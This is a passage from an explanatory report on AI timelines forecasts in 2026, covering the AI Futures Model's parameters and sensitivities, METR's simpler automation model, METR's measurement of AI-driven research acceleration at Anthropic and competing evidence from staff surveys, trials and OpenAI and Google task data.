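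For TED-AI, he instead moved the model's median about a year and a half earlier, to January 2035, because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. For the same reason, he put the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years at 60%, compared with the model's 43%.

Kokotajlo kept the median his parameters produced but widened the distribution on both sides. He said he intuitively expected earlier dates but was mostly deferring to the model. He trusted it less on takeoff than on timelines, and thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than better numbers would.

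Several newspapers compared 2027, the most likely year in the team's earlier forecasts, with the date the new model gives when every parameter is set to its median, and reported that the team had pushed its forecast back. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists this comparison as one of the press's errors. Running a nonlinear model once on median inputs doesn't produce the median of its simulations. For example, AI 2027's time-horizon method gave January 2027 on median inputs with superexponential growth, while the median of Lifland's simulations was August 2027.

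### Why full coding automation moved later

The AI Futures Project compared the two models properly by running both on Lifland's median inputs and asking each for the superhuman coder. The new model gave December 2031. The old one gave January 2027 if time horizons grew superexponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially, so the new date is between 3.25 and 5 years later. The team broke down the five-year difference:

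| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth of the company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Research needs experiment compute as well as labour | 1 year |

The two-year item arose because the old model did not account for discoveries becoming harder to make, and because it gave partly capable AI too large a share of the superhuman coder's speed-up. About half of that excess came from the coding error that titotal's critique had exposed, and the rest came from an optimistic choice of curve. In the new model, with Lifland's median parameters, AI was making software research only 1.1 times as productive at the end of 2025.

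Very little of the five years came from new evidence about AI. About 0.6 years came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted. Most of the rest came from changes in the team's assumptions about research and its inputs. Some of the change predated December, because corrections to the old model had already moved its dates later.

### What the dates are sensitive to

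The two halves of the forecast depend on different parameters. According to Kwa's notes on the team's sensitivity analysis, in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* discussion, the date an automated coder arrives depends most on whether time horizons grow superexponentially, and also strongly on the present doubling time and the time horizon an automated coder needs. All three determine how far along METR's trend the automated coder lies.

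The length of takeoff, the time from an automated coder to superintelligence, depends most on how much research taste AI gains with each doubling of effective compute. Six other parameters can each stretch takeoff beyond six and a half years, including AI's research taste when it first automates coding, the gap in taste between median and top researchers, and how much research slows when experiment compute falls to a tenth.

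Better data on time horizons would therefore narrow the forecast for the automated coder but do little for the takeoff forecast. Still, the two forecasts are linked in the simulations. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have taste doublings that speed up more sharply than in AI 2027, compared with 17% of all runs. This is partly because the modellers assumed that AIs improving quickly at coding also tend to improve quickly at research taste. Kokotajlo doubts the link because he thinks takeoff might be extremely fast if it starts late, since companies would have accumulated so much compute by then.

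### The doubling difficulty growth factor

The doubling difficulty growth factor influences the date more than any other parameter. It sets how hard each doubling of the time horizon is compared with the one before. At a value of 1, the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute. Below 1, growth is superexponential, as in AI 2027's curve, and above 1 it is slower than exponential. In METR's February 2026 research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa reports that this factor alone could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

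A rough calculation shows part of the reason. It assumes that the horizon starts at half an hour, the next doubling takes 5.5 months (Lifland's median), and effective compute grows steadily.

| Horizon an automated coder needs | Years to reach it, factor 0.9 | Years to reach it, factor 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of work | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| 125 years of work | 4.0 | 8.7 |

If effective compute grew steadily, changing the factor from 0.9 to 1 would add almost five years with Lifland's requirement, far less than two decades. In the full model, though, growth in compute and staff slows around 2030. A factor near 1 makes doublings harder, so more of them happen after the slowdown, when they take much longer. It also moves the automated coder's level further away. The automation curve has to reach 100% at that level, so the curve is flatter and AI helps less with the research in the meantime.

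The effect also depends on the other parameters, so the 21-year range does not describe the model as a whole. When Kokotajlo switched to an exponential trend and kept the rest of his parameters fixed, the automated coder came only five years later, in 2034. He requires a much shorter horizon than Lifland, so the switch has fewer doublings to delay. If the recent doubling time of about four months continued, even an exponential trend would produce an automated coder in 2030.

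Kokotajlo also wasn't sure he should have kept the other parameters fixed. A forecaster who rejects the argument for infinite horizons has a different idea of what a horizon means, and might well require a different horizon for an automated coder.

A commenter on the LessWrong post made a related objection. Suppose an automated coder needs a certain amount of effective compute, and a forecaster learns that horizons grow faster with effective compute than expected. The forecaster should then expect the AI to have a longer horizon when it becomes an automated coder, but has no reason to think the job needs less compute. The model, however, holds the required horizon fixed, so it predicts an earlier date. One of the modellers replied that a very long horizon would be direct evidence that an AI could do the job. That is plausible for horizons of weeks or months, but it is hard to say what evidence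 a 125-year horizon would provide, since no coding project takes one person 125 years. If the objection is even partly right, the factor and the required horizon should change together, and varying the factor alone exaggerates the range of dates.

Changing the factor also changes how long takeoff lasts, though apparently only by changing when it starts. Kwa found that the time from an automated coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years at a factor of 0.9 to more than four years at a factor of 1. Someone replying to him delayed takeoff in two ways, using a factor of 0.99 in one run and a present doubling time of 9.5 months in the other. Takeoff started at nearly the same time in both runs, around the beginning of 2040, and lasted four years and two months in each. A later takeoff is probably slower because compute grows more slowly in the 2040s than around 2030.

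Kwa thinks the factor can't be determined precisely, because time horizons are poorly defined for very long tasks. A three-year horizon might mean that AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with less. He would rather forecast from uplift. Kokotajlo agrees that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if someone had measured it well every six months for the past few years, but nobody has.

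### METR's eight-parameter model

Kwa's own model, which took him about 15 hours to build and write up, leaves out time horizons altogether. METR counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and eight in this one. Two equations do all the work:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\,\zeta}\, S^{\,1-\beta}$$

$$f = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = v\,\big(\ln(CS) - \ln E_{\text{half}}\big)$$

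The first equation gives the growth of software efficiency $S$ as a function of human labour $L$, compute $C$ and the share $f$ of research tasks that AI can do. In the model, AI finishes its tasks so quickly that they never delay research, so people work only on the rest. If AI does 99% of the tasks, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour as it would with no automation. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how much labour and compute contribute to research.

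The second equation determines $f$ from effective compute. AI can do half the tasks when effective compute reaches $E_{\text{half}}$, and $v$ sets how quickly the share rises from there. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it.

| Parameter | Meaning | Value or range |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ in January 2026 | Share of research tasks AI can already do (this also fixes $E_{\text{half}}$) | 0.25 to 0.5 |
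| $1/v$ | Slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| $\beta$ | How quickly software gets harder to improve | 0.3 to 1 |
| $\alpha+\zeta$ | Returns to all research inputs together | 0.8 to 1 |
| $\alpha/(\alpha+\zeta)$ | Labour's share of those returns | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Growth of $S$ in January 2026 | Current pace of software progress | 5-fold a year |
| $L$ | Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
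| $C$ | Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029; growth then slows from 2-fold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

The range for $1/v$ means that effective compute has to grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67 to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses, based on other timelines models and on asking around. The simulation samples the uncertain parameters independently.

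In the median run, automation of AI research passes 99% in late 2032 according to the note's summary, but in mid-2032 according to a later passage. Most of the 40 runs that Kwa plots reach that level by the mid-2030s. In most simulations, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its present level, and software efficiency has risen at least 1,000-fold. The note gives the top of the efficiency range as 10 million-fold in one passage and 100 million-fold in another.

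Kwa assumes that time horizons don't grow superexponentially, that AI never does all of the research, and that extra work on one task can't make up for a lack of work on another. He considers these assumptions conservative. The model also has no separate research taste, so it can't produce the runaway improvement in taste that drives the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model. Kwa therefore uses it to forecast when research will be automated rather than to forecast takeoff. However, the model sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute to exactly 1, slightly higher than in the AI Futures Model, and this simplification makes the forecast date earlier.

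To test which parameters matter, Kwa fixed each one at a series of values, drew the others from their distributions, and computed the median date each time. This is better than ordinary one-at-a-time variation because the result doesn't depend on a single baseline for the other parameters. Faster diminishing returns to software research (a higher $\beta$) and slower automation (a higher $1/v$) delay the date most, and the other parameters have modest effects. Even with $\beta$ at 0.9, the median is 2034. Slower automation alone pushes the median past 2036 only when $1/v$ exceeds 3.6, at which point going from 50% to 73% automation takes a 37-fold increase in effective compute.

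### How much the feedback loop contributes

In Kwa's model, the date when AI can do 99% of research tasks depends surprisingly little on AI speeding up research. With every uncertain parameter at the middle of its range, AI can do 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026, and reaching 99% takes a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. Compute initially grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency 5-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that pace stayed constant, AI would reach 99% after 5.7 years, in autumn 2031.

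Solving the two equations step by step with the same values gives early 2033 as the date when AI can do 99% of the tasks, close to Kwa's simulated median. If AI's contribution to research stayed at its January 2026 level and the rest of the model ran as before, the date would be late 2033, so the feedback loop brings it forward by only about nine months. Even with labour's share and the total returns to research both at the top of their ranges, the difference is little more than a year.

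The reason is that the exponent on labour, $\alpha$, is only about 0.21. Raising automation from 37.5% to 99% gives each remaining task 62 times as much human labour, but this multiplies research output by only 2.4. Over the same period, growth in compute alone multiplies output by more than 40. Kwa gives much the same explanation for why labour's share hardly affects the date.

These figures show that a forecaster can expect nearly full automation of AI research in the early 2030s without assuming a powerful feedback loop. They don't show that the loop is weak, because Kwa left out research taste and the other mechanisms through which AI might help most. He did so to test whether the date would hold without them.

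Kwa is less cautious about current software progress. The note gives a single value for its pace, even though Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties behind timelines. Cunningham and colleagues used threefold growth a year and cited an estimate of tenfold. In the constant-pace calculation, threefold growth delays the date by about 17 months and tenfold growth brings it forward by about 14, so the choice of growth rate changes the date more than the whole feedback loop does at the middle values.

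### Agreement between related models

With Lifland's parameters, the AI Futures Model puts the automated coder in late 2030 and the superhuman coder around the end of 2031. Kwa's model, which leaves out time horizons, research taste, superexponential growth and complete automation, has AI automating 99% of AI research in 2032. He concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. This is evidence about structural uncertainty, because Kwa changed the equations and the date stayed in the early 2030s. His model also doesn't use the doubling difficulty growth factor, so critics who reject that factor need a separate objection to his forecast.

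The two models agree less than their dates suggest, because the dates are for different milestones. The AI Futures Model's automated coder does all the coding but may have poor research taste. The simpler model's milestone is an AI that does 99% of AI research, so it also has to choose experiments, which the AI Futures Model leaves to the later stage. Either the simpler model is more optimistic about everything other than coding, or its last 1% contains much of the difficult work.

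Kwa derived his model from the AI Futures Model, which it seems to confirm. Both measure capability by effective compute, assume the automated share follows a logistic curve, and use the same equation for software getting harder to improve. Kwa also chose his path for compute after 2030 to approximate the AI Futures Model's. An error in one of these shared parts would make both forecasts wrong in the same direction, so comparing them would not reveal it.

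Kwa chose the logistic curve because it is the simplest suitable one and because, once AI does more than half of the research, each further gain in capability should automate a constant fraction of what remains. But the last tasks to be automated might be the ones where feedback is slow or success is hard to judge. If going from 95% to 99% automation took twice as many doublings of effective compute as the curve implies, the constant-pace calculation would give an end date about 22 months later.

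Some participants in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* discussion questioned whether forecasts should be based on effective compute. One argued that technological trends are often straighter when plotted against time than against investment, and said that time fits slightly better for semiconductors. If the same is true of AI, a slowdown in compute growth would delay it less than both models predict. Another participant cited a 2013 study of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, in which cumulative production predicted falling costs slightly better than time did. These differences are too small to settle the question, and switching between the two models doesn't test it because both use effective compute.

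The models also differ greatly in their uncertainty. Lifland's simulations gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after 2062. Kwa's ranges have hard limits, and his paths for labour and compute have no uncertainty, so very late dates are nearly impossible in his model. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. By a wall he means that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a new architecture, and companies run out of useful things to spend money on. A forecaster who gives that combination a 30% chance should put much more probability on late dates than the models' agreement on 2032 suggests.

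Kwa would like to test the model on data from before 2026 but thinks this probably isn't feasible, because the main effect he is modelling is the automation of research, and AI automated very little of it before 2025. He suggests improving the inputs by measuring what AI does in actual research, through controlled trials of uplift, records of how people use coding agents, and reports from employees of AI companies. Repeated uplift studies would be especially useful because they would show how fast the automated share of research is rising, one of the two parameters that matter most in his model.

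## METR's measurement at Anthropic and the evidence against it

Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model both start from a figure for how much AI already helps with research, which the modellers had to guess. METR had the chance to estimate it from Anthropic's own records when its staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In findings published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that AI was probably responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. These figures imply a progress multiplier of about 1.7.

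METR calls its access unprecedented. According to Zvi's commentary on the report, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, the amount of code written, spending on AI agents and internal staff surveys. It also conducted about 15 interviews and met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes.

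### How METR arrived at a doubling

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas explains the comparison with invented figures: if the index rose by 15 points a year and then by 30, the pace would have doubled. METR estimated that the later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two years.

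The estimate relies on models that nobody outside the company can test. Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had published lower figures of at least 1.5 in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and then about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Zvi thinks these internal models show that Claude Mythos was not a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, though he says someone who looked only at public models could still describe it that way.

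The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because METR's estimate varied more widely depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, from 1.1 to 2.9 by Lorica's account. Such an index estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the same results it uses to rate the models. Once the best models score near the maximum on the older tests, their ratings depend mostly on a few new ones. In Thomas's example, suppose the index slightly overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests and so gave the latest model 6 points too many. The true gain over the year would be 24 points instead of 30, and the acceleration would be 1.6 instead of 2.

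METR judged that the true figure could easily be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Its staff disagreed, though most of those who worked on the project settled on a doubling. According to the report's list of limitations, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, the acceleration may be larger than METR thinks because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes understated how quickly real-world effects were growing. It may be smaller because AECI mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

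The slow start could make the acceleration look much larger than it was. Anthropic was behind its competitors for part of that period, and a company that is catching up can copy methods that others have shown to work. If a normal pace would have been 20 points a year rather than the 15 in the example, the same recent growth would be an acceleration of 1.5 instead of 2. Comparing Anthropic only with its own past can't distinguish catching up from faster research.

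### The 80% attribution

An acceleration is evidence of a feedback loop only if AI caused it. METR reasoned mainly by elimination. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), METR also considered a hiring spree, a large amount of new data and a big research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted so long.

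The 80% figure applies to the acceleration as of October 2026. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Staff told METR that AI worked mainly as an assistant and made few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more.

METR's argument by elimination depends on having considered every plausible alternative. METR ruled out training compute, the computation used to build models, as the explanation, but Anthropic also uses computation for experiments and for running AI agents. An increase in either could speed up research without appearing in the training compute figure. METR saw data on agent spending and may have allowed for this, but the public version doesn't include enough of the reasoning to show how. METR itself considers the 80% figure very uncertain.

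METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress within the next 12 months, such as shortages of data, compute for training or experiments, or further algorithmic improvements. It found no evidence of a significant one, but its view of individual bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it isn't confident in this conclusion either. Even if no bottleneck appears within a year, compute could still limit progress later, as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates implies.

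### What readers can't check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say whether it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can see the AECI estimate and its interval, but they have to take the attribution largely on trust, and METR acknowledges asking for more trust than it would like.

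Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

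Zvi thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would let outsiders look for mistakes, but might not make the number much more precise.

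### Converting the result to a progress multiplier

The acceleration of 1.9 is not itself a progress multiplier, because part of it came from causes other than AI. If $a$ is the acceleration and $s$ is the share of it due to AI, a simple conversion is

$$m = 1 + s\,(a - 1)$$

With METR's central figures, $m = 1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$. The last column of the table converts $m$ into a multiplier for software progress alone, assuming that growing compute supplies half of all progress at the earlier pace and that AI doesn't speed up that half.

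| Acceleration | AI's share | Overall progress multiplier | Software-only multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 80% | 1.40 | 1.8 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.9 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.72 | 2.4 |
| 2.8 | 80% | 2.44 | 3.9 |

Lowering AI's share from 80% to 50% changes the result about as much as lowering the acceleration from 1.9 to the bottom of its confidence interval. The interval comes from data, but the share is a judgment whose basis is mostly hidden. With both at the low end, an acceleration of 1.3 and a share of 50%, the multiplier is only 1.15.

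The formula compares today's pace with the pace before October 2025, whereas a progress multiplier compares it with the pace the same effort would produce without AI. Correcting for this makes little difference. The other causes alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.18, which would make the multiplier 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. But AI was already helping a little before October 2025. If it made progress 10% faster then, the pace without any AI would now be about 1.09, and the multiplier would be 1.9/1.09, or about 1.7 again.

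Anthropic has set a threshold at which it plans to have much stronger security and internal monitoring in place. Rodriguez describes it as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be otherwise, according to Benzinga (2026). It was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the November findings that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. The raw acceleration of 1.9 almost reaches it, but the threshold concerns AI's contribution, which falls short on the central figures. The plausible range extends well to either side of 2, so the published evidence doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

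Zvi considers the results several months ahead of AI 2027, and says they led many people to expect earlier dates. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, and it applies only to algorithms, so the comparable figure is the software-only 2.4. Steady growth between those two points would reach about 2.4 in October 2026. On this conversion, the speed-up was roughly on the scenario's schedule, but an acceleration of 1.5 would put it well behind and one of 2.8 well ahead.

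### Rising inputs as a rival explanation

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano question what caused the acceleration, not whether it happened. According to Naam's summary of their analysis in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. They leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. A company with that much new income can hire more people, buy more data and run more experiments, even if its training compute keeps growing at the old rate. METR's finding about training compute therefore doesn't refute Imas and Garicano.

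Part of the disagreement may come from accounting. Suppose Anthropic spends ten times as much on running Claude for research. METR would credit AI with the resulting progress, while an economist adding up inputs would count the spending as an input, which leaves less of the progress unexplained. The progress multiplier should compare that progress with what Anthropic would have achieved by spending the money on people and experiments instead. The simple conversion above leaves out this alternative, so the multiplier of 1.7 probably overstates what AI adds somewhat.

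The distinction also affects how far a forecaster can extend the trend. An acceleration caused by faster spending ends when spending growth slows, which happens around 2030 in both the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model. If AI's abilities are the main cause, the acceleration can strengthen as AI improves. If inputs account for half of the acceleration, AI's contribution is a multiplier of 1.45, and if they account for four fifths, it is 1.2.

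Changes in training methods might also explain some of the gain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, gives a related explanation for the recent growth in time horizons of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Companies have been moving more of their compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The post predicts that growth will slow once this training takes up a sizable fraction of compute, in 2026 or 2027.

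The timing weakens this objection to METR. The first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, in the middle of METR's baseline period, so the baseline already includes much of their effect. A further expansion of reinforcement learning after October 2025 could still have contributed to the acceleration, especially on easily checked tasks, where this training works best. If so, some of the acceleration is temporary and unrelated to AI doing research.

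### What staff reports and trials show

Surveys of people who use AI at work suggest very large gains. In October 2026, Anthropic employees reported a 12-fold uplift from using the company's best internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

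METR (2026) had raised similar problems in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the company's staff survey provided little information about the risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the framing could have influenced the answers. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it. Because the survey measures uplift poorly, it can neither establish nor rule out a dangerous acceleration of this kind.

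The best evidence that people misjudge their own gains from AI is a randomised trial that METR ran in spring 2025, described in Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*. METR recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took about 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them 20% more productive.

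The trial is weak evidence about productivity in late 2026 because the tools have changed enormously, but it does show that people can report a speedup when AI slowed them down. The developers overestimated their productivity by a factor of about 1.4. An error of that size would mean that a reported 12 was really between 8 and 9, but there is no reason to expect the same error when people use much more capable AI and answer a casual poll.

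In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but estimated that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR had expected such a gap, because people who can do more in a day will also do things that weren't worth their time before, so their output grows faster than its value. When asked the same question about each date, respondents estimated a 1.3-fold increase in value for March 2025 and a 2-fold increase for March 2026, and predicted a 2.5-fold increase for March 2027.

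The results of Anthropic's older surveys also depended heavily on whom the company asked and what it asked them. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that a study of 132 engineers in August 2025 found they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, mostly tedious ones. A later survey of heavy users found a median uplift of 2 but a mean of more than 3. wunan, a LessWrong user who discusses these figures, suspects that they are inflated. A mean that far above the median implies that some people gave very high answers, so the 12-fold figure, which is also an average, may not describe the typical employee.

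Outsiders' estimates are much lower. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 a few months later. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring. Taken literally, that figure would mean Anthropic could give up its AI and do equally well if every technical employee did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research considers an uplift that large very unlikely, but says it would expect much shorter AI timelines if it were convinced of it.

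Kwa (2026) tried to avoid self-reports by using counts of code. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa's note concludes that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have made its researchers more than twice as productive. For a simple version of the argument, suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that research output depends equally on coding and on everything else:

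$$\text{Output} = \sqrt{\text{code} \times \text{other work}}$$

Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then gives $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.8 times the output.

The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. AI tends to make code easier to produce, which encourages people to write more of it for less benefit. One reader of Kwa's note on LessWrong said that people can now test more product ideas in code but find good ones about as often. If each piece of research required a fixed amount of coding and an equal amount of other work, the useful code could at most double, no matter how fast coding became. An eightfold increase would then consist mostly of code that added nothing to the research.

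### Everyday tasks at OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, uses data on how well AI does the work people at AI companies actually give it. In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly success rates from January to July for internal tasks of different lengths. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model, and OpenAI extended its series in November with a revised method. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the AI's tools.

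These horizons are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. Among the models that METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five additional points on Epoch AI's index. Naam extends this relationship to the current models and gets horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the horizon there, and six hours for Google, 41 times the horizon there. The original AI 2027 forecast is too high by a factor of more than 100. Naam concludes that forecasters should stop extrapolating from benchmarks now that they have data on real work.

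Some of the gap arises because the two measures are based on different people's working times. METR defines a task's length as the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to 10 times faster. People at OpenAI and Google mostly work on code they know well, so a task that takes them 16 minutes might count as more than two hours on METR's scale. If the full factor of 10 applies, the benchmark-based horizons are only three or four times too long.

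Requiring 80% success makes the comparison even more sensitive to a few impossible tasks, because the AI's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on METR's tests but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Suppose that 15% of requests fail whatever the AI does, because the request is unclear or a tool is broken. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the AI must succeed on 94% of the others. If its success rate follows the logistic curve through Opus 4.5's two horizons, this would lower the measured 80% horizon from 27 minutes to about 2.5 with no change in the AI. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but its result depends heavily on how many failures he attributes to the request and the tools.

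The forecasters he criticises also already knew about the gap between tests and real work. Lifland allowed for a factor of 20 when he set the required horizon in the AI 2027 timelines model. A factor of 33 is less than one doubling above that, and would add only a few months to Lifland's forecast.

Naam's finding about growth is more damaging than the gap itself. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either the METR trend or AI 2027 predicted. A constant gap would delay a forecast by a fixed amount, but the delay keeps growing if real work follows a slower trend. A forecaster who accepts this finding should lengthen the doubling time, one of the most important inputs in the AI Futures Model.

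However, four months is a short period from which to infer a trend. As AI improves, researchers also give it harder tasks that they used to do themselves, so its success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat even as it becomes more capable. Benchmarks don't have this problem because their tasks are fixed. OpenAI could separate changes in capability from changes in the tasks by giving old and new models the same sample of real requests.

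Naam's evidence doesn't directly contradict METR's, because he uses almost no data from Anthropic. He says Anthropic hasn't published anything as detailed, and that it was irresponsible for Anthropic to redact METR's most compelling evidence.

### Why the measures can disagree

An AI can speed up work that it can't do reliably. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and giving it to an AI and checking the result takes 10 minutes. If the AI succeeds 60% of the time and the person does the task by hand after each failure, the average time is 10 + 0.4 × 60, or 34 minutes. The person is almost 1.8 times as fast, even though the AI falls well short of 80% success on hour-long tasks. Short horizons at OpenAI and Google are therefore compatible with large gains from AI assistance, the kind of help Anthropic's staff reported. The gain disappears when checking takes as long as doing the work, which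 is more common in research than in coding.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures something different, the amount of work that AI does. It rates each part of the company's AI research on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude "leads" work when it completes most of a task from a general instruction with human oversight. The 26% figure was below 1% in February, and no area is yet fully autonomous. If the 26% were a share of staff time and Claude did all of that work instantly, research would still take 74% as long as before, so it would go at most 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from AI help with the work that people still lead.

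Productivity and overall progress differ the most. The rough calculation below assumes, as the economic models do, that people are a third of the cost of research and that the elasticity between their work and compute is 1. Multiplying their productivity by $u$ therefore multiplies research effort by $u^{1/3}$. The calculation also assumes that software progress speeds up in proportion to research effort, that software and compute growth each supply half of overall progress, and that AI doesn't affect compute growth.

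| Uplift in people's work | Rise in research effort | Overall progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (an outside estimate, early 2026) | 1.17-fold | 1.08 |
| 4-fold (staff reports, spring 2026) | 1.59-fold | 1.29 |
| 12-fold (informal polls, October 2026) | 2.29-fold | 1.64 |

On these assumptions, the central multiplier of 1.7 requires an uplift of about 14, even more than employees reported in the polls that METR considers very weak evidence. The outside estimate of 1.6 is from several months earlier, when the models were less capable, but it would have to rise to about 14 to explain the result. Lower multipliers are easier to reconcile with sceptical views of uplift. For example, if the acceleration is 1.5 and AI is responsible for half of it, the multiplier is 1.25 and the required uplift is about 3.4.

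If METR's central estimate is right and the self-reports are too high, AI must be contributing in a way that this calculation leaves out. It might be improving research taste as well as adding labour, by helping researchers choose experiments they can learn more from for the same compute. In the AI Futures Model, improvements in research taste drive the fastest takeoffs. Faster coding alone would soon be limited by experiment compute. METR's published evidence doesn't separate gains in taste from gains in coding speed, so a forecaster could accept the multiplier of 1.7 and still not know how quickly it will grow.

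## How one group's forecasts moved during 2026

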